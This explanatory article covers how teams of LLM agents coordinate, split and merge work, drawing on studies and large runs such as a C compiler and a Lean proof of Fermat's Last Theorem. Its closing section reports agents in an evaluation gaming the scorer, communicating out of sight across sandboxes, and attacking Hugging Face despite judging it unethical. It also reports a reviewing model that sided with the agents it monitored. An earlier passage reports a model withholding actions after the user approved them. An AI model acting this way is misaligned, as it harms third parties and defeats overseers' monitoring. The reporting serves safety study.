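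Models also differ in how readily they cooperate when no one gives them a score. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, many of them repeated over several rounds. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the model could therefore greatly affect a team whose threads have conflicting goals, even if the threads coordinate as well as before.

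Similarity scores worked much less well in a game where more than two players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot. In Kundu and colleagues' model, a similarity above 1/2 is enough for full cooperation in that game too, so the language models cooperated less than the theory allows. One possible reason is that each player has to count on several others. If each of four others independently matches a player's choice with probability 0.9, all four do so only 66% of the time.

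Meaningless scores also influenced the models. When Kundu and colleagues told them that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored it. Even those two cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but said it was unavailable. A developer could therefore get threads to cooperate by giving them a high score, but the score would not be evidence that they are likely to choose alike.

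### Making threads choose differently

Teams more often need their threads to divide work than to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that identical reasoning helps two copies of a model in games where they should do the same thing, but hurts them in games where they should do different things, because their prompts don't specify which one should give way.

*DPBench* (2026) tests this with the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. When five agents acted simultaneously, they got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the agents exchange one round of messages first made no clear difference for Gemini, which still got stuck in 86.7% of runs.

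Two simple rules reduced Gemini's failures to zero. One has a single philosopher pick up the forks in the opposite order. The other numbers the forks from 1 to 5 and tells everyone to take the lower-numbered one first. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 and one neighbour then both reach for fork 1. One of them has to wait empty-handed, which leaves a fork free so that someone else can finish eating.

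These rules work because they specify what each agent should do. A role that doesn't bear on the choice may not help. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that agents running the same model can still choose the same target when they should choose different ones, if they rely only on a publicly known role or on random sampling. When Ballestero and colleagues gave copies of one model personas based on their human participants, the results moved closer to people's, but the copies still chose the same answer more often than people did when differing was rewarded. In Riedl's number-guessing experiment, personas made threads differ more but didn't reliably make the group succeed. The prompt "you are the second coder, so take the second file" is therefore stronger than "you are the second coder" alone.

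Copies of a model can differ by choosing at random, without being assigned different choices, but language models are poor at choosing randomly. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature made copies differ more, but it also made them match less when they should have matched. Copies that were simply trying to differ agreed 26% of the time. With the same models, agreement fell to 12% when each copy listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random. Truly random choices from 100 answers would match only 1% of the time, although some questions, such as naming a month, have far fewer answers. It is safer for the program to draw the random number and put the result in the prompt.

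Independent random choices can be enough to keep threads' total demand near the capacity of a resource they share. Suppose 100 threads use a server that can handle 60 requests at a time. If each sends a request with probability 0.6, the total will usually be between 50 and 70. But if all the threads see the same record of past traffic and reason alike, they may all send a request or all wait. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) identifies this kind of shared reasoning as the danger that independent randomness protects against.

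Random choice quickly becomes inadequate for dividing a list of jobs. If four threads each choose one of four files uniformly at random, they cover all four only 4!/4⁴ = 9.4% of the time. With the 0.7 favourite from the earlier example, the figure is 1.7%. In both cases, most runs would duplicate work and leave at least one file untouched. If the orchestrator gives each thread a different number and the matching file, they cover all four every time, provided each follows its instruction.

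## What goes wrong when threads divide a task?

Giving each thread its own part of a job prevents duplicate work, but the finished parts may not fit together. Suppose one thread adds tips to the restaurant-bill function while another adds support for yen. Each version may pass its own tests, but the combined function may calculate a tip in yen to two decimal places. A team can lose the information that would prevent this at four points: when the orchestrator assigns the work, while a thread works in a crowded context, when one thread hands over to another, and when the team combines the results.

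### Accuracy before and after merging

Tian, Hu and Du (2026), in *Context as a Resource*, measured these losses in an assistant that receives several requests at once through a single chat window. Their 150 test episodes mixed coding and office work with changes of plan, duplicate alerts and irrelevant group messages. They compared five set-ups on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all with the same underlying agent program, and used programs to check the results:

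- A single session keeps every message in one context and works in one folder.
- A session with subagents has instructions to pass most of the work to subagents or forks.
- A lead with teammates assigns work to threads that share a notice board and can message one another.
- A router with workers has one permanent thread that reads every message and writes each worker a "ticket", a short description of its task. Each worker edits its own copy of the files.
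- ClonAct, Tian and colleagues' own design, has no routing thread and gives each task its own context.

| Set-up | All 150 episodes | Coding plus a read-only request (12) | Conflicting edits, first run (10) | Wait for a status report | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 66.0% | 33.3% | 70% | 28.3 s | 2.44M |
| Session with subagents | 68.7% | 41.7% | 60% | 38.2 s | 2.77M |
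| Lead with teammates | 60.0% | 41.7% | 60% | 42.0 s | 3.80M |
| Router with workers | 72.0% | 66.7% | 10% | 11.9 s | 6.36M |
| ClonAct | 74.7% | 91.7% | 80% | 7.3 s | 3.45M |

Across all episodes, ClonAct did significantly better than the single session, but its lead over the router with workers could easily be chance (p = 0.60). The larger differences are in the columns with only 10 or 12 episodes.

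To locate the losses, Tian and colleagues use three success rates. Let p* be the rate when the model does each task undisturbed, p_loc the rate for work that threads have finished but not yet merged, and p_joint the rate after merging. Then

p* − p_joint = (p* − p_loc) + (p_loc − p_joint)

The difference p* − p_loc is distortion within a context, for example when a thread applies a restriction to the wrong task. The difference p_loc − p_joint is the loss at merging. The two always add up to p* − p_joint because p_loc cancels out, but measuring them separately shows where a set-up needs repair.

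Tian and colleagues applied it to ten pairs of features that require changes to the same code. The model completed both features in nine of the pairs when it worked undisturbed, so p* is 90%.

| Set-up | Correct before merging | Lost within contexts | Lost at merging | Correct after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session, one run | 70.0% | 20.0 points | 0 points | 70.0% |
| Router with workers, three runs | 90.0% | 0 points | 56.7 points | 33.3% |
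| ClonAct, three runs | 86.7% | 3.3 points | 23.3 points | 63.3% |

The router's workers did as well as the undisturbed model until the program merged their edits. ClonAct, which tests each merge before accepting it, kept nearly twice as many pairs working. It led in all three runs, but with only ten distinct pairs the difference was not significant (p = 0.156). The single session had nothing to merge, and its one run scored higher than ClonAct's average. This experiment therefore gives little reason to use several threads for edits that conflict.

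### Poor assignments

An orchestrator can cause a failure before any thread starts work. The best-known attempt to count such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Experts read 150 records of runs and sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then helped label a larger collection, which grew to 1,642 records from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev.

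| Category | Share of labelled failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent departs from the task specification or repeats a finished step |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores another's input or doesn't ask for missing information |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early or checks its result badly |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often teams failed or identify which mistake caused a run to fail. A single thread can also repeat a step or misread its instructions. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, so the frequencies may not hold for current teams.

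Clearer role prompts address only part of the problem. According to *ToMAS* (2026), which builds a test from failures of this kind, written roles and procedures reduce design failures, but misalignment between agents persists. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list of failures to agents that represent different people and have private information. The failures it finds in both settings include delegation without integration, in which an agent hands out work but doesn't properly use the result, and scope distortion, a change in what the task covers. Scope distortion gets worse when the agents answer to different people.

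A task can also be too small to divide. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues describe a Minecraft task that a single agent finished in three turns: it looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A three-agent team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and the third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only one agent had useful work, and the messages between agents used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

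### A restriction that leaks into another task

When one context holds several tasks, the model has to work out which instructions apply to which task. Tian and colleagues tested this with 12 episodes that combined a coding task in progress with a request to look something up without changing anything. The single session passed only four, often because it applied the ban on changes to the coding task as well. Using subagents raised the total only to five. A fork would inherit the misapplied ban along with the rest of its parent's history.

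Separate workers did better but did not remove the problem. In one episode, the router had already opened a ticket to add a new data type to Outlines, a programming library. The user then asked for a short report on the release and added "do not modify business code", meaning only that the report should not involve edits. The router applied this to the open ticket too, so the worker changed no files, and the tests failed because the new type didn't exist.

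The worker had its own context, but its instructions came from a thread whose context held both tasks. ClonAct put the report in a separate read-only context. The coding thread never received the restriction and passed all 84 tests. An orchestrator that must handle both requests could at least write the scope into each instruction, as in "make no edits while preparing the release report". Tian and colleagues did not test whether that alone would prevent the leak.

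A crowded thread also makes other requests wait. A user who asks how the work is going may not get an answer until a long series of tool calls ends. The single session took 28.3 seconds on average to answer such questions. The router took 11.9 seconds because it didn't do the work itself.

### What a handoff leaves out

A handoff is usually much shorter than the context it comes from, so the thread that writes it has to guess what the recipient will need. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists four kinds of handoff error from a system called AgentAsk. The restaurant-bill team could make all of them:

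- A data gap would occur if the planner left out the yen.
- Referential drift would occur if "the total" included the tip in one thread and excluded it in another.
- Signal corruption would occur if the planner wrote 1,000 where the user had written 100.
- A capability gap would occur if the orchestrator asked the planner, which has no tools, to run the code.

The ticket system in Tian and colleagues' experiment lost details in this way. Ten episodes gave the assistant two everyday errands in different apps. With GPT-6-Luna, the router sometimes left a recipient or a date out of the ticket, or rejected the request as irrelevant, and it passed none of the ten. A single session passed five and ClonAct passed six. The router also scored lowest with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passing five episodes, while the single session passed nine and ClonAct passed eight.

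Tian and colleagues also changed ClonAct to write tickets. Its pass rate fell from 77.3% to 54.5% on 22 episodes in which a conversation led to a task. It also fell from 81.6% to 68.4% on 38 episodes without such a handoff, so the tickets may not explain the whole drop.

Written handoffs can work if the team designs them carefully. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes agents that investigate security alerts. A Director asks the questions, Experts gather evidence and a Critic checks it. Because an investigation can involve hundreds of model calls, the program replaces the message history between an agent's calls with three documents: the Director's journal of decisions and open questions, the Critic's scored review of the findings, and a timeline of well-supported events.

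The Critic can open the tool call that an Expert cites and read the original result instead of relying on the Expert's summary. Of 170,000 findings, it rated 25.8% below "plausible", including 15.4% for which it judged that the Expert had given no evidence or misread it. Slack doesn't compare the model's ratings with the truth, but they suggest that a team should not pass every finding on unchecked. Slack's engineers also warn, from experience rather than a controlled comparison, that sharing too little makes an investigation incoherent, while sharing too much encourages agents to confirm what others already believe.

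### The cost of a routing thread

A routing thread also rereads its own history. Suppose each of T incoming messages adds a tokens to the router's context and the router runs after every message. It then processes

a + 2a + … + Ta = aT(T + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 240 messages, the number of events in one of Tian and colleagues' longer tests, that comes to 28,920a, although the messages themselves contain only 240a. Compaction limits this growth once the context is full.

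Over the 150 episodes, the set-up with a router used 2.6 times as many tokens as the single session. It cost $11.33, versus $4.69 for the single session and $6.92 for ClonAct. Prompt caching kept the cost ratio between the router set-up and the single session slightly below the token ratio.

A router can use more tokens when requests arrive slowly than when they arrive quickly. When requests arrived about every 30 seconds, the router ran 94 times per stream of 240 events, and its own calls used 36.9 million tokens. At two and a half times that rate, many messages arrived together and the router handled them in batches. It ran 12 times per stream and used 13.8 million tokens.

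### How ClonAct avoids rewriting the task

ClonAct keeps a task in one context from the first question to the finished work:

1. A classifier decides whether a new message is noise, belongs to an existing task or starts a new one. It outputs probabilities and writes no text.
2. For a new task that needs discussion, the program opens a context in read-only mode. The thread can inspect files and ask the user questions.
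3. When the user confirms the plan, the program gives the same thread its own copy of the files and lets it edit them.
4. While the threads work, the program records which functions each one reads and changes. If two of them touch the same function, it sends an alert, and a thread can then read the other's changes.
5. Before a thread's edits reach the main version of the project, the program tries the merge in that thread's own copy.

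The context of task k has the form

Cₖ = T ⊕ Sₖ ⊕ Hₖ

where ⊕ joins texts end to end. T is an opening that all the tasks share, Sₖ contains the user's messages about task k, and Hₖ contains the record of tool use. The common opening suits prompt caching. When the context becomes too long, the program shortens only Hₖ, so the user's own words remain and no thread has to paraphrase them.

Tian and colleagues base the design on the threads' shared weights. People in an organisation need to hand off work because they know different things, but moving a task from a thread that already has the right text to a "specialist" with the same weights adds no knowledge and may lose some.

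The classifier accounts for only 12 cents of the $6.92. DeepSeek can also supply the probabilities itself, through single-token replies. ClonAct solved 49 of 60 episodes this way, compared with 48 using the separate classifier.

A thread that keeps the whole conversation can remain cautious after the read-only stage is over. GPT-6-Luna failed all six episodes of one kind of office task under ClonAct. In three of them, it withheld actions or asked for more confirmation even after the user had told it to go ahead. Two of those three also failed in the single session and with the router, so ClonAct was not the only cause.

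ClonAct's advantage over a single session also depended on the model. In a set of 90 episodes, ClonAct solved 83.3% with DeepSeek, compared with 77.8% for the single session, and 56.7% with Qwen3.8-Flash, compared with 51.1%. With GPT-6-Luna, it solved slightly fewer than the single session, 48.9% compared with 50.0%. ClonAct was consistently better at keeping read-only requests separate from other work and at answering status questions quickly.

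### Edits that pass alone and fail together

In an example from Jinja2, a library for filling in text templates, merging lost part of one worker's change. One worker had to add an option called case_sensitive to a function that groups items, and another had to add one called reverse to the same function. Each changed the function's first line, which lists its options, and passed its own tests. After the second merge, the first line no longer included case_sensitive, so code that used that option failed.

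In ClonAct, the second thread received an alert about the shared function and read the first thread's changes four times. During the trial merge, it wrote a version with both options, which passed all the tests.

The program handles the trial merge in one of three ways. If two sets of edits touch separate code, the program accepts them without calling the model. If git reports a conflict, the thread receives the other task's purpose and changes, writes a combined version and runs the tests. If git merges the text cleanly but both threads changed the same function, the program still runs the tests for both features.

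The last path matters because git compares lines of text and doesn't check whether two changes make sense together. When Tian and colleagues added the trial merge to the router with workers, 19 merges needed attention. Git reported a conflict in only eight. In the other 11, both threads had changed the same code but git reported no conflict.

With this addition, the router's score on conflicting edits rose from 10% to 80%, matching ClonAct's score in the same run. This is good evidence that the trial merge accounts for most of ClonAct's gain on these edits. The size of the improvement is less certain because the researchers tested the combination only once, and the plain router's 10% was its worst result. It scored 40% and 50% in later runs. On ten pairs that didn't conflict, the router scored 80% without the trial merge and 60% with it, a difference of two pairs. The trial merge also added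 about two minutes per episode.

Teams of agents that combine opinions instead of code can similarly accept information that none of them had, or lose information that one of them had. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. Both are single cases.

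### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether threads can avoid incompatible edits by talking to each other. It used 652 programming tasks, the source of Tian and colleagues' conflicting pairs. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same open-source library. Each worked on its own machine and could message the other at any time. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. Programmers had already written a combined solution for every set of features, so each task was possible.

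Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, since almost any arrangement solved the easiest tasks and failed the hardest.

The messages made up as much as 20% of the agents' actions. They reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to build. In one failed task, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would change, so their work merged smoothly, but the result was wrong because they never discussed the values their code had to use.

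When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of merges conflicted, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. These associations don't prove that planning prevents conflicts, because agents that are coping well may also be more likely to plan.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
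|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent knew its partner's plan and worked as if the partner's code would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent left a question unanswered or failed to share something important |

In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner, which couldn't see the first agent's machine, had relied on the report. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact first line of a new function, or the change itself, into their messages. A program that runs a trial merge goes further because it tests the work without relying on any agent's report.

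A smaller test on 46 tasks varied the number of agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies a rate of about 83% for each (√0.686 ≈ 0.83). Three features would then all succeed 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual results were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

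### How team structure affects errors

No agent was in charge in CooperBench, but many teams have an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues compared several team structures on the same total budget. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but agents can also send some messages directly to each other.

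The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

| Type of task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The type of task mattered more than the team's structure. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while others looked at regulation and operations, and the orchestrator then combined their reports. On command-line tasks, where agents had only two tools, the centralised team scored 19.2% lower than a single agent and the independent team scored 1.7% higher. Across all six types of task and all the team structures, the difference from a single agent averaged −0.3%.

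Having an orchestrator check the work reduced some mistakes. Agents overlooked something already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But the extra communication channels in hybrid teams introduced other mistakes. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, was 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

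Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents (63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%). In their statistical model, the amplification figure on its own did not significantly predict success.

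The fixed budget helps to explain why more coordination often didn't help. A trial allowed about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average. A single agent took 7.2 turns, which left about 670 tokens per turn. A centralised team took 27.7 turns, with about 170 tokens each, and a hybrid team took 44.3 turns, with about 110.

### Which failures come from sharing a model

Most of these failures would affect any team that divides a task. Two programmers who can't see each other's work can change the same function in incompatible ways, and a summary can omit a date no matter which model reads it. Role flipping also occurs between agents running on different models. When workers made conflicting edits in Tian and colleagues' study, they had usually solved their own tasks, so a blind spot in the weights can't explain why the merged code failed.

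Sharing a model is more likely to matter when a handoff leaves a gap, such as the missing yen, because every thread tends to fill it with the same assumption. No thread then asks about the gap, and the omission goes unnoticed because the threads agree.

Two copies of a model might also choose the same names and conventions, which would make their code easier to merge. But they might insert code in the same place, and those edits could conflict. The main CooperBench results don't show whether sharing a model helps or hurts overall, because each model worked with a copy of itself. A proper test would change only the partner, using models of similar strength, and keep the tasks, messages and merging rules fixed.

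In a preliminary comparison on web research by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams in which every agent used the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute mostly to the stronger member. The mixed teams often included weaker models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, but it does suggest that changing models won't fix a poor division of work.

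### When to keep one thread and when to split

A single thread suits work in which each step depends on earlier ones or several changes affect the same code. Its context already contains its earlier decisions, so it needs no handoff, and there is nothing to merge. The proof that one thread can reproduce a team applies only if every agent receives the whole history, so it doesn't cover threads that divide the text. Tian and colleagues also cite an October 2026 Anthropic article that reports deployments where merging subagents back into the main agent improved both quality and efficiency.

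Splitting a task works well when its parts depend little on one another, as in some financial analyses. It also helps when requests arrive faster than one thread can handle them. Tian and colleagues tested this with three streams of 20 tasks, none of which required conflicting edits. The table gives the share of tasks finished within ten minutes and the average wait, counting an unfinished task as ten minutes.

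| Set-up | A request every 30 seconds | A request every 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Single session | 91.7%, 119 s | 90.0%, 223 s |
| Session free to delegate or not | 96.7%, 72 s | 66.7%, 298 s |
| Lead with teammates | 93.3%, 120 s | 95.0%, 128 s |
| Router with workers | 86.7%, 177 s | 93.3%, 143 s |
| ClonAct | 96.7%, 89 s | 95.0%, 119 s |

At the slower rate, a session that could decide when to use subagents had the shortest average wait, because it did small jobs directly. At the faster rate, the same freedom caused a serious failure in one stream. The main thread spent more than 12 minutes on a single coding turn, and although it finished all three coding tasks, none of the 17 errands was done in time. A developer who expects such surges should have the program open separate threads rather than leave the choice to a busy main thread.

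The best number of threads depends on what the developer wants to save. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason in teams of more than three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in application development is lowest at about eight agents. Total token use still rises as the team grows, so a team of eight doesn't necessarily use the fewest tokens overall, and low use per agent doesn't show that the software is better.

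In the restaurant-bill function, tips and yen both affect rounding, so one thread should normally make both changes. A second thread could write the user guide at the same time, as long as it gets the final list of options before it finishes. If a deadline requires two coders, they should first agree on how the function represents money, and the program should run both sets of tests on the merged version before accepting either change.

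## What has happened when dozens or hundreds of threads worked together?

CooperBench tested threads working in pairs. In 2026 Anthropic ran teams of 16, several dozen and 1,000 threads on single projects, and in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a team that nobody had planned. These cases show which problems appear at this size and what people did about them. None was a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from them how a different team would have done.

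| | C compiler | Fermat proof | Fermat rerun | July incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | 1,000 | About 1,200 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | One internal Claude model | An early Claude Fable 5.2 | About 95% one internal OpenAI model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who assigned work | Agents chose tasks; a person gave some of them special jobs | Agents chose from a graph of unproved statements | A lead agent | Agents assigned work to one another |
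| What they shared | A code repository | The graph and the accepted proofs | A code repository and a database | A service for installing software, which became their message board |
| What people did | Wrote the tests and the program that ran the agents | Occasionally set priorities | Supplied the statements to prove, then gave no directions | Launched an evaluation in which each agent should have worked alone |

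### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks for just under $20,000. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. This one has about 100,000 lines and can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

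The team had no orchestrator. For each agent, a short script ran Claude Code in a loop, opening a new session in a fresh container (an isolated working environment) whenever the previous one ended. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, so each agent was a series of about 125 separate sessions. Each new session got the state of the project from progress files that earlier sessions had written.

Task locks kept the threads from duplicating work:

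1. A thread claims a task by writing a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", into a folder of current tasks.
2. If two threads claim the same task, git forces the second to pick another.
3. The thread works in its own copy of the code, merges the other agents' changes, uploads the result and removes its claim.

Carlini found that a thread usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. Threads of one model probably tend to pick the same one, as they do with focal points, so the locks may have prevented a lot of duplicate work.

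The locks worked while there were many separate tasks. At first each agent could take a different failing test, and later a different open-source program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Having 16 agents didn't help. Sixteen different models would have hit the same bug, because all the agents were running the same compiler on the same kernel.

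Carlini solved the problem by giving each agent a different part of the kernel to test. A program compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agent's share of the files was fine. If it didn't, the agent could compile more of them with GCC to narrow down the fault. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files expose a bug and each agent gets a random 5% of the files. On average, each agent then has one of the 20, and any two agents share only 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 of them. The method is weaker for bugs that appear only when Claude's compiler compiles two particular files together, and the project needed a further search to find such pairs.

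Carlini also gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, one worked on the efficiency of the compiled programs, one reviewed the design as a Rust developer would (the compiler is written in Rust), and one wrote documentation. There was no comparison team without these roles. The agent working on the compiled programs had limited success, since they still run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisations switched off. Willison quotes an outside review by the compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who compared the result to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write.

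The agents wrote the code without supervision, but most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the environment around them. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared code. So a person noticed both this problem and the pile-up on the kernel, and designed the fixes.

### Dozens of agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version in which a computer can check every step, written in the language Lean. Dozens of agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens.

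Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, adds that they duplicated work. The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia.

Prove2Me keeps a graph of mathematical statements. An agent can split a statement S into smaller ones, S₁ to Sₖ, and write a proof that

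S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ ⇒ S

where ∧ means "and". Once the platform has accepted proofs of all k smaller statements, S counts as proved. Other agents can look up which statements are still open, and each proof has its own file, so agents working in parallel don't edit the same text.

The graph helps agents hand off work unusually well. An agent that has to prove S₂ needs its exact wording and the definitions it uses, but not the conversation in which another agent thought of it. Most software tasks have less complete specifications.

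Working separately produced a lot of repetition. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes an assessment by Claude that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of text elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents also judged difficulty poorly. They estimated that one step would take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, although its proof depended on a result estimated in the project to take months.

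Agents reviewed one another's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, a reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Later that day, a reviewer rechecked a lemma after another agent objected and found a mistake in its own argument. Threads of one model can evidently catch each other's errors, but these examples come from excerpts selected mostly by Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how many false statements the reviewers missed.

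Those misses could waste time but hardly make the final theorem wrong, because Lean rejects proofs of false statements. Shared blind spots are much less dangerous here than in work that only another thread checks. The platform checked each proof separately, against only the statements it relied on, but after the run the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems together and confirmed the result with two independent checking programs.

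Peng occasionally gave instructions, such as to finish one of the major theorems soon. Humans wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They also chose the platform, and judging by the failed attempts, that choice made more difference than any instruction during the run.

### One lead and 999 helpers

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's guidance. A team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using roughly two million output tokens per agent. The team used a third as many output tokens in total as the first run, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

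The prompts set out only a hierarchy. One agent was the lead, with instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were helpers, who were to expect work from the lead and check with it if a task was unclear. The team had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, or about 17 agents per statement, so the lead had to divide the work much more finely. A program sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to continue.

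A shared database took over part of the graph's job. Agents used it to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Such databases can process many simultaneous changes without mixing them up, which a team of 1,000 needs. Each agent submitted proofs from its own branch of the code to a common main version, where a program graded them.

In some trials, hardware limits caused failures before coordination problems did. When agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processor time. Martin's team then gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine.

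The second team started with the list of 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The agents in August had to work out much of this themselves. The model, team size, tools and starting material all differed between the two runs, so we can't tell from comparing them what the hierarchy contributed, or whether general tools and a newer model make a specialised platform unnecessary.

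The safeguards had several layers. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments with no internet access. The only way out was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the code repository and the database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin explains that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents.

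### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known security flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox and should have worked alone. Researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

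The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs could not be exploited in the way the task required, so agents assigned those programs looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they could produce the "flag", the data meant to prove success. But their instructions allowed only the intended method, and they expected the scoring program to read their records and reject a flag obtained any other way. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, and stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive.

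As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents spent days trying to defeat, so the flags the agents already had would probably have passed. The agents' belief in the check came only from their instructions and their reading of a paper about the test.

The agents developed team roles that nobody had assigned. One agent started the main message board by asking for help. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task arrived and became an important coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments. These made up about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed some of the work on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents also adopted words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to manage shared resources, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

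Some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to risk ruining their own tasks by running experiments that would give the group information. This produced several results that even long-running single agents would probably not have achieved. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and it's hard to say how much of the coordination advanced its aims and how much was a distraction.

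More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis behind this account to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. When one instance understated how deceptive an action had been, a second suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious. The researchers checked what they could by hand and did not notice deliberate deception, but they could not rule it out.

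### Stated and enforced separation

The four cases all combine instructions with restrictions in software, in different proportions.

| Case | Stated to the agents | Enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
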